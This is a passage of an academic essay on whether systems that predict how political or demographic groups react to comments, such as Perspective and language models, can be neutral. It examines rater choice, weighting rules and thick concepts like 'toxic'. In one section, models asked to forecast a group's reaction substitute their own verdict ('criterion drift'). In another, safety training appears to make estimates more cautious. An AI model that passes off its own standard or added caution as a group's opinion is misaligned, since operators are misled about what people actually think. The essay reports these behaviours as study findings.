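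People might be better than software at guessing what offends others. The same researchers recruited 753 Americans (267 Democrats, 266 Republicans and 220 Independents) to judge 2,310 of the comments. About 20 people rated each comment, including at least six from each political group. Each rater said how offensive they found the comment and how offensive they thought members of the other two groups would find it. The second task is called perspective-taking.

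Democrats and Independents agreed moderately well about what would offend Republicans, with a kappa of 0.49. Their predictions matched Republicans' own answers less well, at 0.37 and 0.35. A moderation team of Democrats and Independents could therefore look consistent in judging what offends Republicans and still often be wrong. Republicans had similar trouble predicting what would offend the other two groups. For example, they expected Independents to be offended by a comment saying that Trump and everyone associated with the insurrection belonged in prison, but the Independents were not.

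Perspective-taking also helped little in the study's general sample of 1,110 comments. The table compares each group's actual answers with another group's own reactions, then with that other group's forecasts.

| Group whose reaction is in question | Other group | Kappa with the other group's own reactions | Kappa with the other group's forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | Democrats | 0.34 | 0.37 |
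| Republicans | Independents | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Democrats | Republicans | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Democrats | Independents | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Independents | Republicans | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Independents | Democrats | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Asking Democrats what offended *Democrats* would have been about as good a guide to what offended Republicans as the forecasts were. The forecasts did better by at most 0.04, and in two of the six cases they did worse.

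On 600 comments containing the word "abortion", Republicans and Independents agreed even more closely about what would offend Democrats, with a kappa of 0.57. Yet their forecasts matched the Democrats' actual answers no better than chance. That is discouraging for anyone trying to guess how the other side will take comments A and B, but it may overstate the problem. On 600 comments about guns, nearly every kappa was close to zero, even between groups' own reactions, which suggests that something besides misunderstanding lowered the scores. Six or seven people are a small sample of a party, and kappa can also fall sharply when nearly all the answers are the same.

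Asking the people concerned corrects bad guesses. A random sample of 400 members of a group gives the share who react in a particular way with a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points. The first premise therefore seems true if it is about groups rather than individuals. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at three collections in which several people had judged each text. No single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people labelled the same text. Two people from the same demographic group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups. Political allegiance may matter more for comments about abortion. Still, the average reaction among Catholics is a rather poor guide to how any particular Catholic will react.

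### Estimates from language models

A site can't poll 400 people about every comment, so it needs a system that estimates f*. Amin and colleagues tested whether language models can do this, using 120 online comments. On average, about 55 women, 54 men and 15 non-binary people had judged each comment, and the share of each group that called it toxic served as the true value. Separate groups of people, and models from six families including GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, then estimated that share without seeing the judgements.

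A single GPT model estimate of how women would judge a comment's toxicity was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's direct ratings. It was also more accurate than one person's guess about how the group would judge the comment, even when that person belonged to the group. People tended to underestimate how many members of the group would call a comment toxic.

Three to five ratings is a low standard, though. A single woman can only answer yes or no, so if 60% of women would call a comment toxic, her answer misses the true share, f*, by 40 or 60 points. With k raters, the expected squared error is f*(1 − f*) / k. For this comment, it is 0.08 with three raters and 0.048 with five, which means typical errors of about 28 and 22 points. A model with errors of that size could easily put the comment on the wrong side of a 0.7 threshold.

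Nor does it help much to ask the model again. Amin and colleagues split the expected squared error of an average of k estimates into three parts:

bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k.

Here bias is the estimates' average error, V is how much individual estimates vary, and γ is how strongly their errors are correlated. Only the last term shrinks as k grows. A model gives nearly the same answer each time, so V is small and most of its error is bias, which repetition doesn't reduce. Direct ratings from a random sample don't have this bias, so a large enough survey will always be more accurate than the model.

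Bias tends to be worse for small or specific groups. Suppose that 80% of abortion opponents keep their views mostly to themselves and 20% are activists, and that 30% of the quiet ones and 80% of the activists would call comment B toxic. Then 40% of all abortion opponents would call it toxic (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8). If activists wrote half of the model's training text by abortion opponents, the model may estimate 55%. The smaller a group is, the less text there is to correct such an error. In a test on chatbot conversations that over 100 people had judged for safety, all 16 models made larger errors as the group narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women, and then to college-educated Black and Latino women. But several models did better on young men with little education than on young people in general, perhaps because such men write a lot online.

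A model can also have a low average error and still fail to predict how two groups differ. Some comments strike nearly everybody as toxic, so a model can score well by giving every group the same estimate. Amin and colleagues therefore tested whether models could predict the difference between two groups' reactions to each comment. For women and men, the best models did about as well as people. For men and non-binary people, forecasts made by members of each group had a correlation of 0.31 with the real differences, while several models scored below 0.08. This test is harder and more relevant to abortion, where a site's operators already know that both comments are heated and want to know who objects to each one.

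### When a forecast turns into a verdict

A system asked to predict a group's reaction may instead judge the comment itself. Some models did this when Amin and colleagues let them reason step by step before answering. For a comment declaring that men are trash, Qwen3 32B reasoned that non-binary people aren't men, so the comment did not target them, and estimated that 42% of them would call it toxic, but 89% did. The model had worked out whether the comment *ought* to count as toxic for non-binary people, who evidently objected to its general hostility.

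Amin and colleagues call this criterion drift. The model answers "Does it meet the definition of toxic?" instead of "How many of these people would call it toxic?" In the non-binary test, this lowered the estimates. Qwen3 8B became more accurate, because it had guessed 79% on average when the true figure was 63%, but models that already guessed too low became less accurate. With or without this drift, the output is a percentage attributed to a group, so an operator could mistake the model's own standard for public opinion.

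Training a raw language model to be a helpful assistant may have a similar effect. In the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, the average bias on women's judgements rose from about one percentage point before that training to about ten afterwards. Its total error still fell, because its answers became far more consistent. Amin and colleagues suspect that safety training makes models more cautious, though they say their comparison can't prove it. If they are right, the estimate partly reflects the developer's view of what users should be careful about.

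Wang and colleagues found that models can predict reactions better when they first estimate how people in general would react to a text, then consider whether a particular audience would react differently. In one example, a model correctly predicted that a Japanese reader would take offence at a text on a historically sensitive subject, although most readers accepted the text. Among models that received only instructions, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the average correlation with a whole population's reactions rose from 0.43 without demographic information to 0.54 with this kind of reasoning. For particular groups, it rose only from 0.27 to 0.30.

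The two findings are compatible because Amin and colleagues switched on each model's built-in reasoning without directing it, while Wang and colleagues told the model what to reason about. Wang and colleagues' baseline also reasoned about the text, so they tested the value of thinking about the audience, not of reasoning in general. An operator can probably reduce criterion drift with careful instructions, but would need real people's answers to check whether the instructions worked.

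### Forecasts of political audiences

Amin and colleagues warn against extending their results to politics without new tests. The studies closest to such tests are not very reassuring.

Pihulski and Kocoń (2025), in *Language, Culture, and Ideology*, asked eight models to judge 297 tweets about the 2020 US election as four invented people would: a far-right conservative, a moderate conservative, a centrist and a progressive. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, which reason before they answer, produced clearly different verdicts for the four people. The verdicts from DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini, which don't, barely differed between them. But the researchers never compared these verdicts with those of real conservatives or progressives. The prompts also contained part of the answer. One described Linda Carter, the moderate conservative, as someone who "might label overtly vulgar or conspiratorial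 tweets as offensive, even from the right".

A model can also take on a partisan's loyalties. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had models, including some from Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, answer as invented characters from the political extremes. The characters hardly affected overall accuracy at detecting harmful content, but left-wing and right-wing ones flagged different things, and on a political task they tended to defend their own side. Real partisans do this too, so the bias might even make predictions of their reactions more accurate. But a site that used one such character's answers to moderate content would be enforcing that character's politics.

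Models may exaggerate the differences between the groups they simulate. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared models, including two versions of Claude and a larger Llama, with real respondents to social surveys. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were 1.5% for people and up to 67% for a model. These surveys measured opinions rather than offence, but a model that exaggerated offence in the same way would predict that abortion opponents are nearly unanimous about comment B when many of them would be indifferent to it.

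Different models also reproduce different stereotypes. In *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026), simulated American partisans gave opinions after receiving briefing material. GPT-5.1's errors fitted a stereotype of partisans who hate the other party, while Gemini's fitted a stereotype of partisans who favour their own. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) tested whether AI could make news more acceptable across party lines, using 176 real Republicans matched with 176 simulated by o3-mini. The AI helped, but less than the simulation had predicted.

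Some evidence suggests that models are closer to one side by default. *Hope vs. Hate* (2025) had Americans label comments on news about LGBTQ+ people and compared their labels with those of GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Mistral. The models seemed to match Democrats and Independents better than Republicans. A system that reports a reaction without naming a group might therefore be reporting Democrats' reaction.

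When Weerasooriya and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to predict what would offend each party, its answers agreed more with the majority of the nine classifiers than with the human raters. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and current models may do much better. But of the studies described here, only this one compared a model's predictions of *offence* with the answers of real partisans, and it had about six partisans per party for each comment.

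Human ratings can also correct a model's estimates. In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026), GPT-5.2's estimates of how offensive different age groups found a text were off by more than 19 percentage points on average, even when the prompt assigned it a persona. Two methods that combine the model's answers with human ratings reduced the error to about 4 and 6 points. So the second premise could become roughly true of a system whose operator keeps surveying the group in question.

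### What a perfect predictor leaves undecided

Now suppose the engineering succeeds completely, so that a site can enter any statement and any group and receive the exact value of f*. It enters comments A and B and gets these invented figures:

| Share who would call the comment toxic | Comment A | Comment B |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who oppose abortion | 20% | 70% |
| Adults who support abortion rights | 75% | 15% |

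All four numbers are accurate, and no one's politics affected how they were calculated. But if the site consults only abortion opponents and removes whatever most of them call toxic, it deletes B and keeps A. If it consults only supporters of abortion rights, it deletes A and keeps B. If it consults both groups, it still has to decide how much each should count.

Reporting a single fact takes no side, but choosing which facts to report can. A local newspaper that reports every burglary by an immigrant and none by anyone else takes a side, even if every sentence it prints is true. The designer can answer that customers make the selection themselves, since they can enter any group they like. That is a fair answer as long as the tool is equally accurate for every group. If it predicts the reactions of college graduates better than those of evangelical farmers, customers who ask about the farmers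 get a worse service.

Someone also has to choose which question the system predicts answers to. "Is this toxic?", "Does this hurt you?", "Would you leave the discussion?" and "Should the site remove this?" can have different answers for the same comment. In the general sample that Weerasooriya and colleagues used, Democrats and Republicans each wanted to ban only 23% of the comments they found offensive, and Independents only 17%. A site that predicted offence perfectly and removed whatever offended would delete many comments that the offended people would have left up.

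The wording of the question may even favour one side's sensitivities. Republicans in that study marked 94% of the comments containing a common four-letter swear word as offensive, compared with 88% for Democrats. Democrats took offence at some comments without swearing that Republicans accepted, such as one that called concern about Covid deaths fear-mongering. A question about "rude language" would presumably pick up more of what bothers Republicans, and a question about "harmful claims" more of what bothers Democrats. Even if a system predicted the answers to both questions perfectly, its developers would still have to choose which one to use.

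Finally, a forecast doesn't determine how it should be used. A site may delete comment A because 75% of abortion-rights supporters would call it toxic, while a campaign that wants to enrage those supporters may print it on a billboard for the same reason. Weerasooriya and colleagues point out that somebody could reverse a moderation filter so that it hides the inoffensive posts and shows the offensive ones. The forecasts would be just as accurate. Even a site with better intentions needs a rule that f* does not contain before it can call comment A a violation.

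Jigsaw wrote Perspective's question and picked the people who answered it before any customer used the system. This counts against designers who accept the points above but say that they supply the number while their customers make the choices.

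## Whose reactions are counted, and how they are combined

When Jigsaw built Perspective, it had to decide who would rate comments and how to combine their ratings when they disagreed. Any system that predicts reactions depends on both decisions, and nobody can derive either from the ratings. Answers from 1,000 raters show what those people thought, but not whether they were the right people to ask or how much it should matter that 200 of them disagreed with the rest.

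### Five ways to score the same two comments

Suppose that comment A, which calls abortion murder, offends 70% of progressives and 20% of conservatives, while comment B, which calls abortion bans slavery, offends 20% of progressives and 70% of conservatives. If the two groups count equally, each comment scores 45%, and a site with a 50% threshold publishes both.

Real groups of raters are often lopsided. When Weerasooriya and colleagues first recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, 66% of their 117 raters were Democrats and 23% were Republicans, so they reserved places for each party in the main study. If a site kept the original ratio, ignored the independents and treated the two parties as progressives and conservatives, comment A would score

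(66 × 70% + 23 × 20%) / (66 + 23) ≈ 57%.

B would score 33%, so the site would flag only A. This can happen even if nobody at the site has an opinion on abortion, as long as its recruiters accept whoever signs up.

If w is the progressives' share of the total weight, A scores 20% + 50% × w and B scores 70% − 50% × w. The site flags A when w is above 0.6 and B when w is below 0.4. A newspaper in a county where four in five adults are conservative might reasonably match its raters to its readers. Then w would be 0.2, A would score 30%, B would score 60%, and the newspaper would flag only B. Equal weights, which may seem the natural default, would give the minority in that county as much say as the majority. Someone also has to choose to balance political camps rather than age groups or regions.

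Another way to combine answers is a majority vote, which labels a comment toxic if more than half of its raters say it is. If five people drawn at random from the mostly Democratic pool judge each comment, a majority will object to A about 63% of the time and to B about 20% of the time. The vote widens the gap between the comments from 24 percentage points to 43. With hundreds of raters, A would almost certainly be labelled toxic and B not toxic, although 43% of the pool doesn't mind A and 33% objects to B.

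A site could instead use the share of objectors in whichever group is most offended. A and B would then both score 70%, however many people from each side signed up. But recognising more groups can raise this score and never lower it. Suppose that B offends 94% of the most devout quarter of conservatives and 62% of the others. The conservative average is still 70%, but if the site treats the devout as a separate group, B's score rises to 94%. Small groups also produce extreme scores by chance, since three raters will sometimes all object.

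The last option is to ask only the people a comment is about. Comment A accuses people who vote for abortion rights, and comment B accuses people who vote for bans. If we use progressives and conservatives as proxies for those voters, both comments score 70% again. This rule differs from the most-offended rule when outsiders mind a comment more than its targets do, for example when young readers dislike a joke about pensioners that pensioners enjoy.

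| Rule | Comment A | Comment B | Flagged at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 45% | 45% | Neither |
| Average, 66 to 23 weights | 57% | 33% | A |
| Majority of a large pool, same weights | Toxic | Not toxic | A |
| Most offended group | 70% | 70% | Both |
| Only the voters accused | 70% | 70% | Both |

Every row follows from the same reactions, and none contains a mistake.

### Early experiments with different raters

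Researchers began to measure the effect of raters in the late 2010s, using classifiers much simpler than today's language models. *Like trainer, like bot?* (Binns, Veale and colleagues, 2017) used comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Ten people had rated each comment on how likely it was to "make you leave a discussion", so they were reporting their own reactions. Jigsaw's later rating form referred to "a user" instead. About 56% of the raters were men and 29% were women, and the rest gave another answer or none.

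For each comment, the researchers drew ten ratings at random from the men, from the women or from a balanced mix. They repeated this until they had 30 sets of labels, then trained a classifier on each set. The women had rated comments as slightly less toxic than the men had, and agreed with one another slightly less than the men did.

The classifiers trained on men's ratings caught 46% of the comments that men considered toxic, but only 42% of those that women did. Those trained on women's ratings showed a similar gap, catching 47% of what men considered toxic and 43% of what women did. Perhaps women's judgements were harder to learn because they varied more. Binns and colleagues describe the disparity as more false positives by women's standards, but the rates they report show more missed toxic comments by those standards and a similar false positive rate for both groups.

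They concluded that there can be "no such thing as a 'neutral' classifier". Their argument depends on the fact that people contest the limits of acceptable speech, not on differences of a few percentage points, which could hardly support such a strong claim. They add that even if a community agreed about every training example, its classifier would still apply past standards to future comments. This is a good argument against value-freedom, but it doesn't show that every classifier is equally partial. They also write that no formula can determine how far a classifier must reflect each viewpoint. Some communities want a narrow standard that suits their members, while others want to attract people who disagree.

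Raters can also misread a way of speaking that they don't share. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two widely used collections of tweets. In one, the more a tweet's vocabulary resembled African American English, a family of dialects common among Black Americans, the more likely raters were to have labeled it offensive (a correlation of 0.42). In the other, the correlation with the label "abusive" was 0.35.

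A classifier trained on the first collection wrongly flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English and 9% of those in English more typical of white Americans. The raters' labels determined which tweets counted as inoffensive, so if the raters were too harsh on the dialect, the real gap was larger. Perspective also gave "I saw his ass yesterday", an ordinary sentence in the dialect, a score of 95%, while the equivalent in general American English scored below 10%.

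The researchers then had new raters judge 1,351 tweets. When raters were told nothing about the author, they said in 42.5% of their answers that a tweet in African American English could offend someone, and in 26.9% that it offended them personally. When the instructions drew attention to the author's likely race, these figures fell to 30.1% and 18.0%. Three-quarters of the raters were white, and some may have been lenient to avoid seeming prejudiced. Still, the experiment shows that a designer who chooses a reference group also has to decide what to tell its members about the speaker.

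In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) studied how raters' beliefs relate to their judgments. They had 641 Americans judge 15 posts: five with anti-Black content, five in African American English and five with swearing. Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs considered the anti-Black posts less racist (correlation −0.57), as did more conservative raters (−0.44). But more conservative raters found the swearing somewhat more offensive (0.17), so they were not more lenient about every kind of post. Raters' race mattered less than their beliefs. Black raters gave the anti-Black posts an average offensiveness score of 3.85 out of 5, and white raters gave them 3.59.

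Part of the correlation with racist beliefs was almost inevitable, because people rarely call a post racist when they agree with it. The writer of one post asks why there is no white history month, and the scale measures roughly that kind of resentment.

A second experiment, with 173 raters and 571 posts, was closer to ordinary practice. The links between beliefs and ratings were weaker, and political leaning no longer had a significant effect on judgements of anti-Black posts. Perspective's scores for those posts correlated slightly more with the judgements of raters high in racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of other raters (0.17), but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

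Sap and colleagues recruited for political diversity, yet 59% of the raters in their first experiment were liberal and 29% were conservative. They also point out that some earlier hate speech projects deliberately chose raters with liberal views. Those projects may have had good reasons, such as wanting people who would notice racism, but a site that uses their data adopts that choice, whether or not its operators know about it.

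### What a group's reaction amounts to

These experiments might suggest that each group has its own reaction, which a system could simply look up. Later work makes this harder to believe. Wang and colleagues divide every judgement into three parts:

judgement = shared baseline + demographic shift + individual remainder.

In the invented example, the baseline for A is 0.45 and the progressives' shift is +0.25, which add up to 0.70. A progressive who calls A toxic gives a judgement of 1, so the remainder is 0.30. A progressive who doesn't mind A gives a judgement of 0, so the remainder is −0.70.

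In real data, the remainder is by far the largest source of disagreement. The most that any single trait explained was 6.2% in a collection with raters in 21 countries, and 2.6% and 1.7% in the other two collections. Two raters gave the same label 63% to 71% of the time, and raters from the same demographic group agreed only slightly more often.

But a trait that explains little of the variation can still go with a large gap between group averages. Suppose two groups of equal size judge a comment, 45% of all raters object, and the trait that separates the groups explains 6.2% of the variation. Then about 57% of one group and 33% of the other object, which is far enough apart to fall on opposite sides of a threshold. In the invented example, the groups are 50 points apart, and politics explains 25% of the variation (0.25² divided by 0.45 × 0.55). The study didn't test political leaning, so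 it doesn't show whether real political differences are that large.

A group's reaction therefore makes sense only as a share of its members. "Progressives find A offensive" is false of three in ten progressives. The share may still be the right measure for a site with millions of readers, because individual differences cancel out in a large group. But many datasets have only about five raters per comment across all groups, which is too few to show how any one group reacted.

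Some group differences disappear when analysts combine comments. Across A and B together, progressives object 45% of the time, and so do conservatives. An analyst who compared only these averages would conclude that politics makes no difference. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, warn against this mistake and propose testing each comment before drawing conclusions about the whole collection. They look for polarised comments, whose ratings cluster at two separate points on the scale. In four collections, the raters' gender and race helped explain the clusters, and groups further apart, such as irreligious and very religious raters, disagreed more.

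However, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos could not trace all polarisation to groups. In two collections with five or six raters per comment, some comments stayed polarised however they divided the raters. They suspect that the people who would have explained the split were missing from the pool, though with so few ratings it could also be chance. They estimate that about 20 raters per comment are enough for a reliable analysis.

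Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, also found that group differences depend on the text. They analysed over 205,000 ratings from four collections, allowing for differences in how strict raters are and how bad texts are. In the two collections they analysed in full, one of which recorded political leaning, no rater trait had a reliable effect by itself. Traits mattered in combination with particular features of a text. For example, hateful words raised older raters' scores more than younger raters'. The patterns also differed between collections, so a site can't safely assume that a difference found on one forum holds on another.

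### The people a comment is about

If most group differences depend on the text, perhaps the choice of whose judgements count should too. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, argue that members of a group are usually well placed to judge whether a statement demeans it, because they bear the harm and probably have the most relevant experience of it. The first reason is about fairness and would hold even if outsiders could guess perfectly. The second is about accuracy, so it also favours outsiders who know the group well. As an example, Fleisig and colleagues cite research on tweets about gangs, in which people familiar with the community's language made better-informed judgements than ordinary raters.

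A majority vote can hide a small group's view. If one rater in ten is Muslim and five random raters judge each comment, 59% of comments about Muslims will have no Muslim rater. When there is one, the other four can outvote that person. Raters' judgement may also depend on what they think of the group being discussed. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) found that raters were more alert to hate speech against groups they considered competent. A vote among outsiders would then give the least protection to the groups they consider least competent.

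In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence on how the judgments of targets and outsiders differ. They collected about 40,000 ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. For each post, three members of the group it was about and three outsiders judged whether it would be toxic *to that group*, so the outsiders had to take the members' perspective.

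The two panels reached different verdicts on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders usually saw too much harm, particularly in posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. For posts about Asian people, they more often missed harm that Asian raters saw. A site that gave priority to the verdicts of the targeted group's members might therefore remove *fewer* posts about some groups. Existing moderation tools, including OpenAI's, matched those members' verdicts only 63.6% of the time on average.

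Some of that 27.5% disagreement between members and outsiders is probably due to chance in who did the rating. Suppose that 40% of a group's members would call a post toxic. Two panels of three members from that group, each deciding by majority, would disagree about the post 46% of the time, though they would disagree much less about clear-cut posts. Members' and outsiders' ratings did differ significantly overall, although only slightly for posts about Latino and Mexican people. The posts were machine-written, as were the surrounding conversations that the researchers added to many of them.

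Suvarna and colleagues want ratings by members of the targeted group to be the standard for detecting toxicity. But someone must first decide which groups can be targets. They chose eight from a list of 13, keeping those that were most likely to face online hate in North America and were also well represented on their recruitment website. That choice is sensible for an experiment, but it leaves out Christians, men and people on either side of the abortion debate.

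*Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) describes three ways a definition of hate speech can treat dominant groups, meaning those that a society's institutions generally favour. It can exclude them, include them like any other group, or include them under stricter conditions, for example only when someone calls for violence against them. Which groups count as dominant depends on where a site operates. Abortion opponents may be dominant in one American state but not in the next, and a national newspaper has readers in both.

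Both sides can claim to be the target. Women who have had abortions can say that A calls them murderers, although it mentions only voters. Abortion opponents can say that B compares them to slaveholders. Both authors could reply that they are defending victims, who are the unborn for A's author and women under an abortion ban for B's. The unborn can't submit ratings.

If the site treats everyone a comment accuses as a target, it flags both comments, and probably much else that people write about abortion. If it uses the list of eight groups instead, it might ask women about A and have nobody to ask about B. Women's ratings wouldn't give one side's view anyway, since many women oppose abortion. The site can't identify the target without some idea of who is wronging whom, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

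Giving priority to the reactions of the people targeted is more convincing when the target is obvious, as with a slur aimed at a minority. Counting all raters equally isn't obviously more neutral in that case, because it lets people the slur doesn't harm decide.

### Models that keep the disagreement

A developer can predict each rater's answer separately and decide later how to combine the predictions. Fleisig and colleagues built a system that does this. One part predicts which group a text is about. Another predicts how an individual would rate the text on a scale from 0 to 4, using that person's demographic traits and answers to a short survey about their experience of online content. The system then retrieves the predicted ratings of people who belong to the group the text is about.

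Without information about the raters, the system's predictions of individual answers were off by 0.88 points on average. Adding either demographic traits or survey answers about online experience reduced the error to 0.79, and adding both reduced it to 0.69. A site could therefore learn about as much from a few questions about online experience as from asking people for their race or sexual orientation. The system also predicted how much raters would disagree, so an operator could send divisive comments to a person for review. An operator could also use the predicted answers to simulate a jury with a chosen composition, but this would again require choosing a reference group.

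*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) found that algorithms predicted ratings least accurately for the people who disagreed most with other raters. The study tested 15 algorithms on 46 collections of English text. Most of them were designed to predict individual raters' answers rather than a single correct label. The researchers measured each rater's disagreement by how often other people had given the same text a different rating. With ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1, each standard deviation of extra disagreement added 0.025 to the squared error.

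The researchers had also expected worse predictions for people who had rated few texts, but found no significant effect. They only observed these patterns and didn't test whether adding or removing people's ratings would change them. Still, the main result suggests that a system can store every dissenting answer and be bad at predicting how dissenters will rate a text.

In the mostly Democratic pool from the start of this section, an average conservative would disagree with 56% of the other raters about A and B, and an average progressive with 43%. If Lowmanstone and colleagues' result holds there, the system would predict conservatives' answers least accurately, and conservatives are also the smaller group. Having the same few conservatives rate more comments might not help much, but recruiting more conservatives might, because their answers would then be less unusual.

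## Offence that is felt and offence that is warranted

Even with the right raters and a settled way to combine their answers, a site knows only what share of them call a comment toxic. People sometimes take offence for no good reason, and sometimes miss an insult that ought to offend them. The site therefore has to decide whether it cares about the offence people feel or the offence they are right to feel. The word "toxic" makes this choice easy to overlook, because raters can use it for either.

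### What kind of word "toxic" is

Philosophers call concepts like "cruel", "rude" and "courageous" thick, because they describe and evaluate at once. Somebody who calls an act selfish says that a person put themselves first, and normally also that this was bad. "Bad" is thin, since it conveys almost nothing about what happened. The English philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the label in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains that he thought the facts guide people in applying a thick concept, and that once it applies, it often gives them a reason to act.

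Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. The part about people leaving is a prediction that anyone could check, whatever their values, but the three adjectives are evaluations. Disrespect, for instance, is a failure to show someone the respect they are owed. A cartoonist who draws a dictator as a pig shows him no respect, but people who like the drawing may deny that he was owed any.

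"Hateful" also seems to be a thick term. *Conceptual Frontiers in the Understanding of Hate Speech* treats the ordinary concept of hate speech as thick, because people who use the term both describe a remark and condemn it. Two people can therefore agree about everything a remark means and still disagree about whether it is hate speech. One of the book's examples is calling someone a "male chauvinist pig", which one person may consider hateful and another righteous.

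Philosophers disagree about whether the description in a word like "rude" can be separated from the evaluation, as a value-free score requires. R. M. Hare and Simon Blackburn thought it could. On a simple version of this view, "rude" means "causes offence by showing a lack of respect", with a condemnation added. A designer could then drop the condemnation and score speech on the description alone.

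Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that anyone who accepts that a remark causes offence by showing a lack of respect has to accept that it is rude, and that calling it rude condemns it. A common reply is that people can agree that a dance is an overt sexual display without condemning it as lewd, because they see nothing wrong with such displays, and they don't seem to contradict themselves. Likewise, someone may admit that a comment offended churchgoers by showing no respect for their bishop, but think that the bishop deserved the disrespect.

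Williams and Hilary Putnam thought the descriptive and evaluative parts could not be separated. Those who agree often rely on John McDowell's argument about an outsider who cannot even imagine holding the sexual morality behind a word like "lewd". The outsider could memorise everything a community has called lewd but could not reliably predict what it would call lewd next, because only the community's way of evaluating things connects the cases. If toxicity is like that, software has no purely descriptive property to detect.

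A classifier has no moral outlook and can still predict which comments raters will call toxic, but it learned to do so from the verdicts of people who have one, so it isn't a clear counterexample to McDowell. It also struggles with cases such as reclaimed slurs, where knowing the point of the word matters most. People misjudge those cases too, so the classifier's errors don't prove McDowell right. In any case, Hare's view helps the designer less than it seems to, because even if a score for "offends by showing a lack of respect" condemns nothing, a site that deletes high-scoring comments does condemn them.

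### "This change reduced toxicity by 10%"

Companies and researchers also use thick concepts in statistics. A site might start inviting users to rephrase comments that score high for toxicity, and later announce, "This change reduced toxicity by 10%." The sentence looks as factual as one about spelling mistakes. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova calls such sentences mixed claims.

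A mixed claim is an empirical claim about a cause or a statistical relation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgement. One of her examples is that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. Testing this claim requires deciding whether well-being consists of pleasant feelings, satisfaction with one's life or something closer to flourishing.

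The site's announcement meets both conditions, and the value judgement can change the result. Suppose the site used to receive 100 insulting comments a day, plus 40 that courteously described some group as inferior. After the change it receives 90 and 50, because some commenters removed the insults and kept the message. Toxicity has fallen by 10% if the word means insults, stayed the same if it covers both kinds of comment, and risen by 25% if it means treating groups as inferior.

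A defender of value-free science would reword the claim, using Ernest Nagel's distinction between endorsing an ideal and estimating how far something fits it. The site should then say, "*If* toxicity is whatever our raters call toxic, this change reduced it by 10%." This wording doesn't commit anyone to a view about how people should talk. It is a more careful version of the designers' claim that they only predict reactions.

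Alexandrova replies that Nagel's approach only moves the value judgement, because somebody still has to choose the definition that follows "if". Choosing "what our community calls toxic" doesn't solve this when its members disagree, because any method of resolving their disagreement also rests on values. Researchers can't test every proposed definition, and they need a reason to leave some out. They also can't let philosophers or voters settle the values at the start and then study only the facts, because new value judgements keep coming up during the work. In a toxicity study, for example, somebody makes one when writing screening questions for raters and deciding which answers are wrong.

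None of this makes the reworded sentence false or partisan, and a careful engineer could honestly say it. The problem arises when someone drops the "if", as the writer of a press release usually would. Alexandrova calls this danger inattention, and mentions a British Treasury economist who insisted that cost-benefit analysis is simply what evaluation *means*. The other danger she names is imposition, where a measure has a view built into it that the people it covers have good reason to reject.

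Alexandrova doesn't want scientists to give up mixed claims, which she thinks can be objective if people have examined the values in them through an open procedure. Researchers should first state the value judgements behind their measure, then check whether the result holds for people who would define the variable differently. If the site's insults and its courteous put-downs had both fallen by 10%, it could have reported the fall without deciding which of them counts as toxicity. When the result does depend on the definition, she wants the affected people to deliberate about it with the researchers. Her model is a consultation by Britain's Office for National Statistics, which asked the public between 2010 and 2012 what a measure of national well-being should include.

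A site could easily state the values and test rival definitions. Consultation seems harder to transfer from well-being to toxicity, because people have a special claim to say what their own well-being consists of, whereas a measure of toxicity affects what some people may say to others. Authors and their targets both have a stake and often want opposite things. Alexandrova writes that the outcome deserves trust at least from people who were heard and whose views are "admissible in a democracy". In a dispute over hateful speech, the participants would partly be arguing about which views are admissible.

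### The dilemma

If every felt offence counts equally, the people who take offence most easily have the most influence. Suppose a site removes any comment that offends at least 30% of its readers. A political movement includes 40% of readers, and half of its members are offended by a comment that criticises their leader. Nobody else is, so the comment offends 20% of readers and stays up. Over the next year, the members encourage one another to take such criticism personally, until 80% of them are offended by it. The comment now offends 32% of readers, so the site removes it, although its wording hasn't changed and the members' offence may be sincere.

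Measuring felt offence also favours whatever most people believe. In a devout town, "There is no God" may hurt more people than "Atheists have no morals". A system that predicted the town's reactions perfectly would then rate the first statement as more offensive, and so treat disagreement with the majority's creed as harm.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill considers a bigot who complains that other people's worship hurts his feelings. Mill replies that there is "no parity" between a person's feeling for their own opinion and someone else's offence at their holding it, just as there is none between an owner's desire to keep a purse and a thief's desire to take it. He also distrusts offence as a test of whether an argument is fair, because people feel offended whenever an opponent presses them hard and they can't easily answer.

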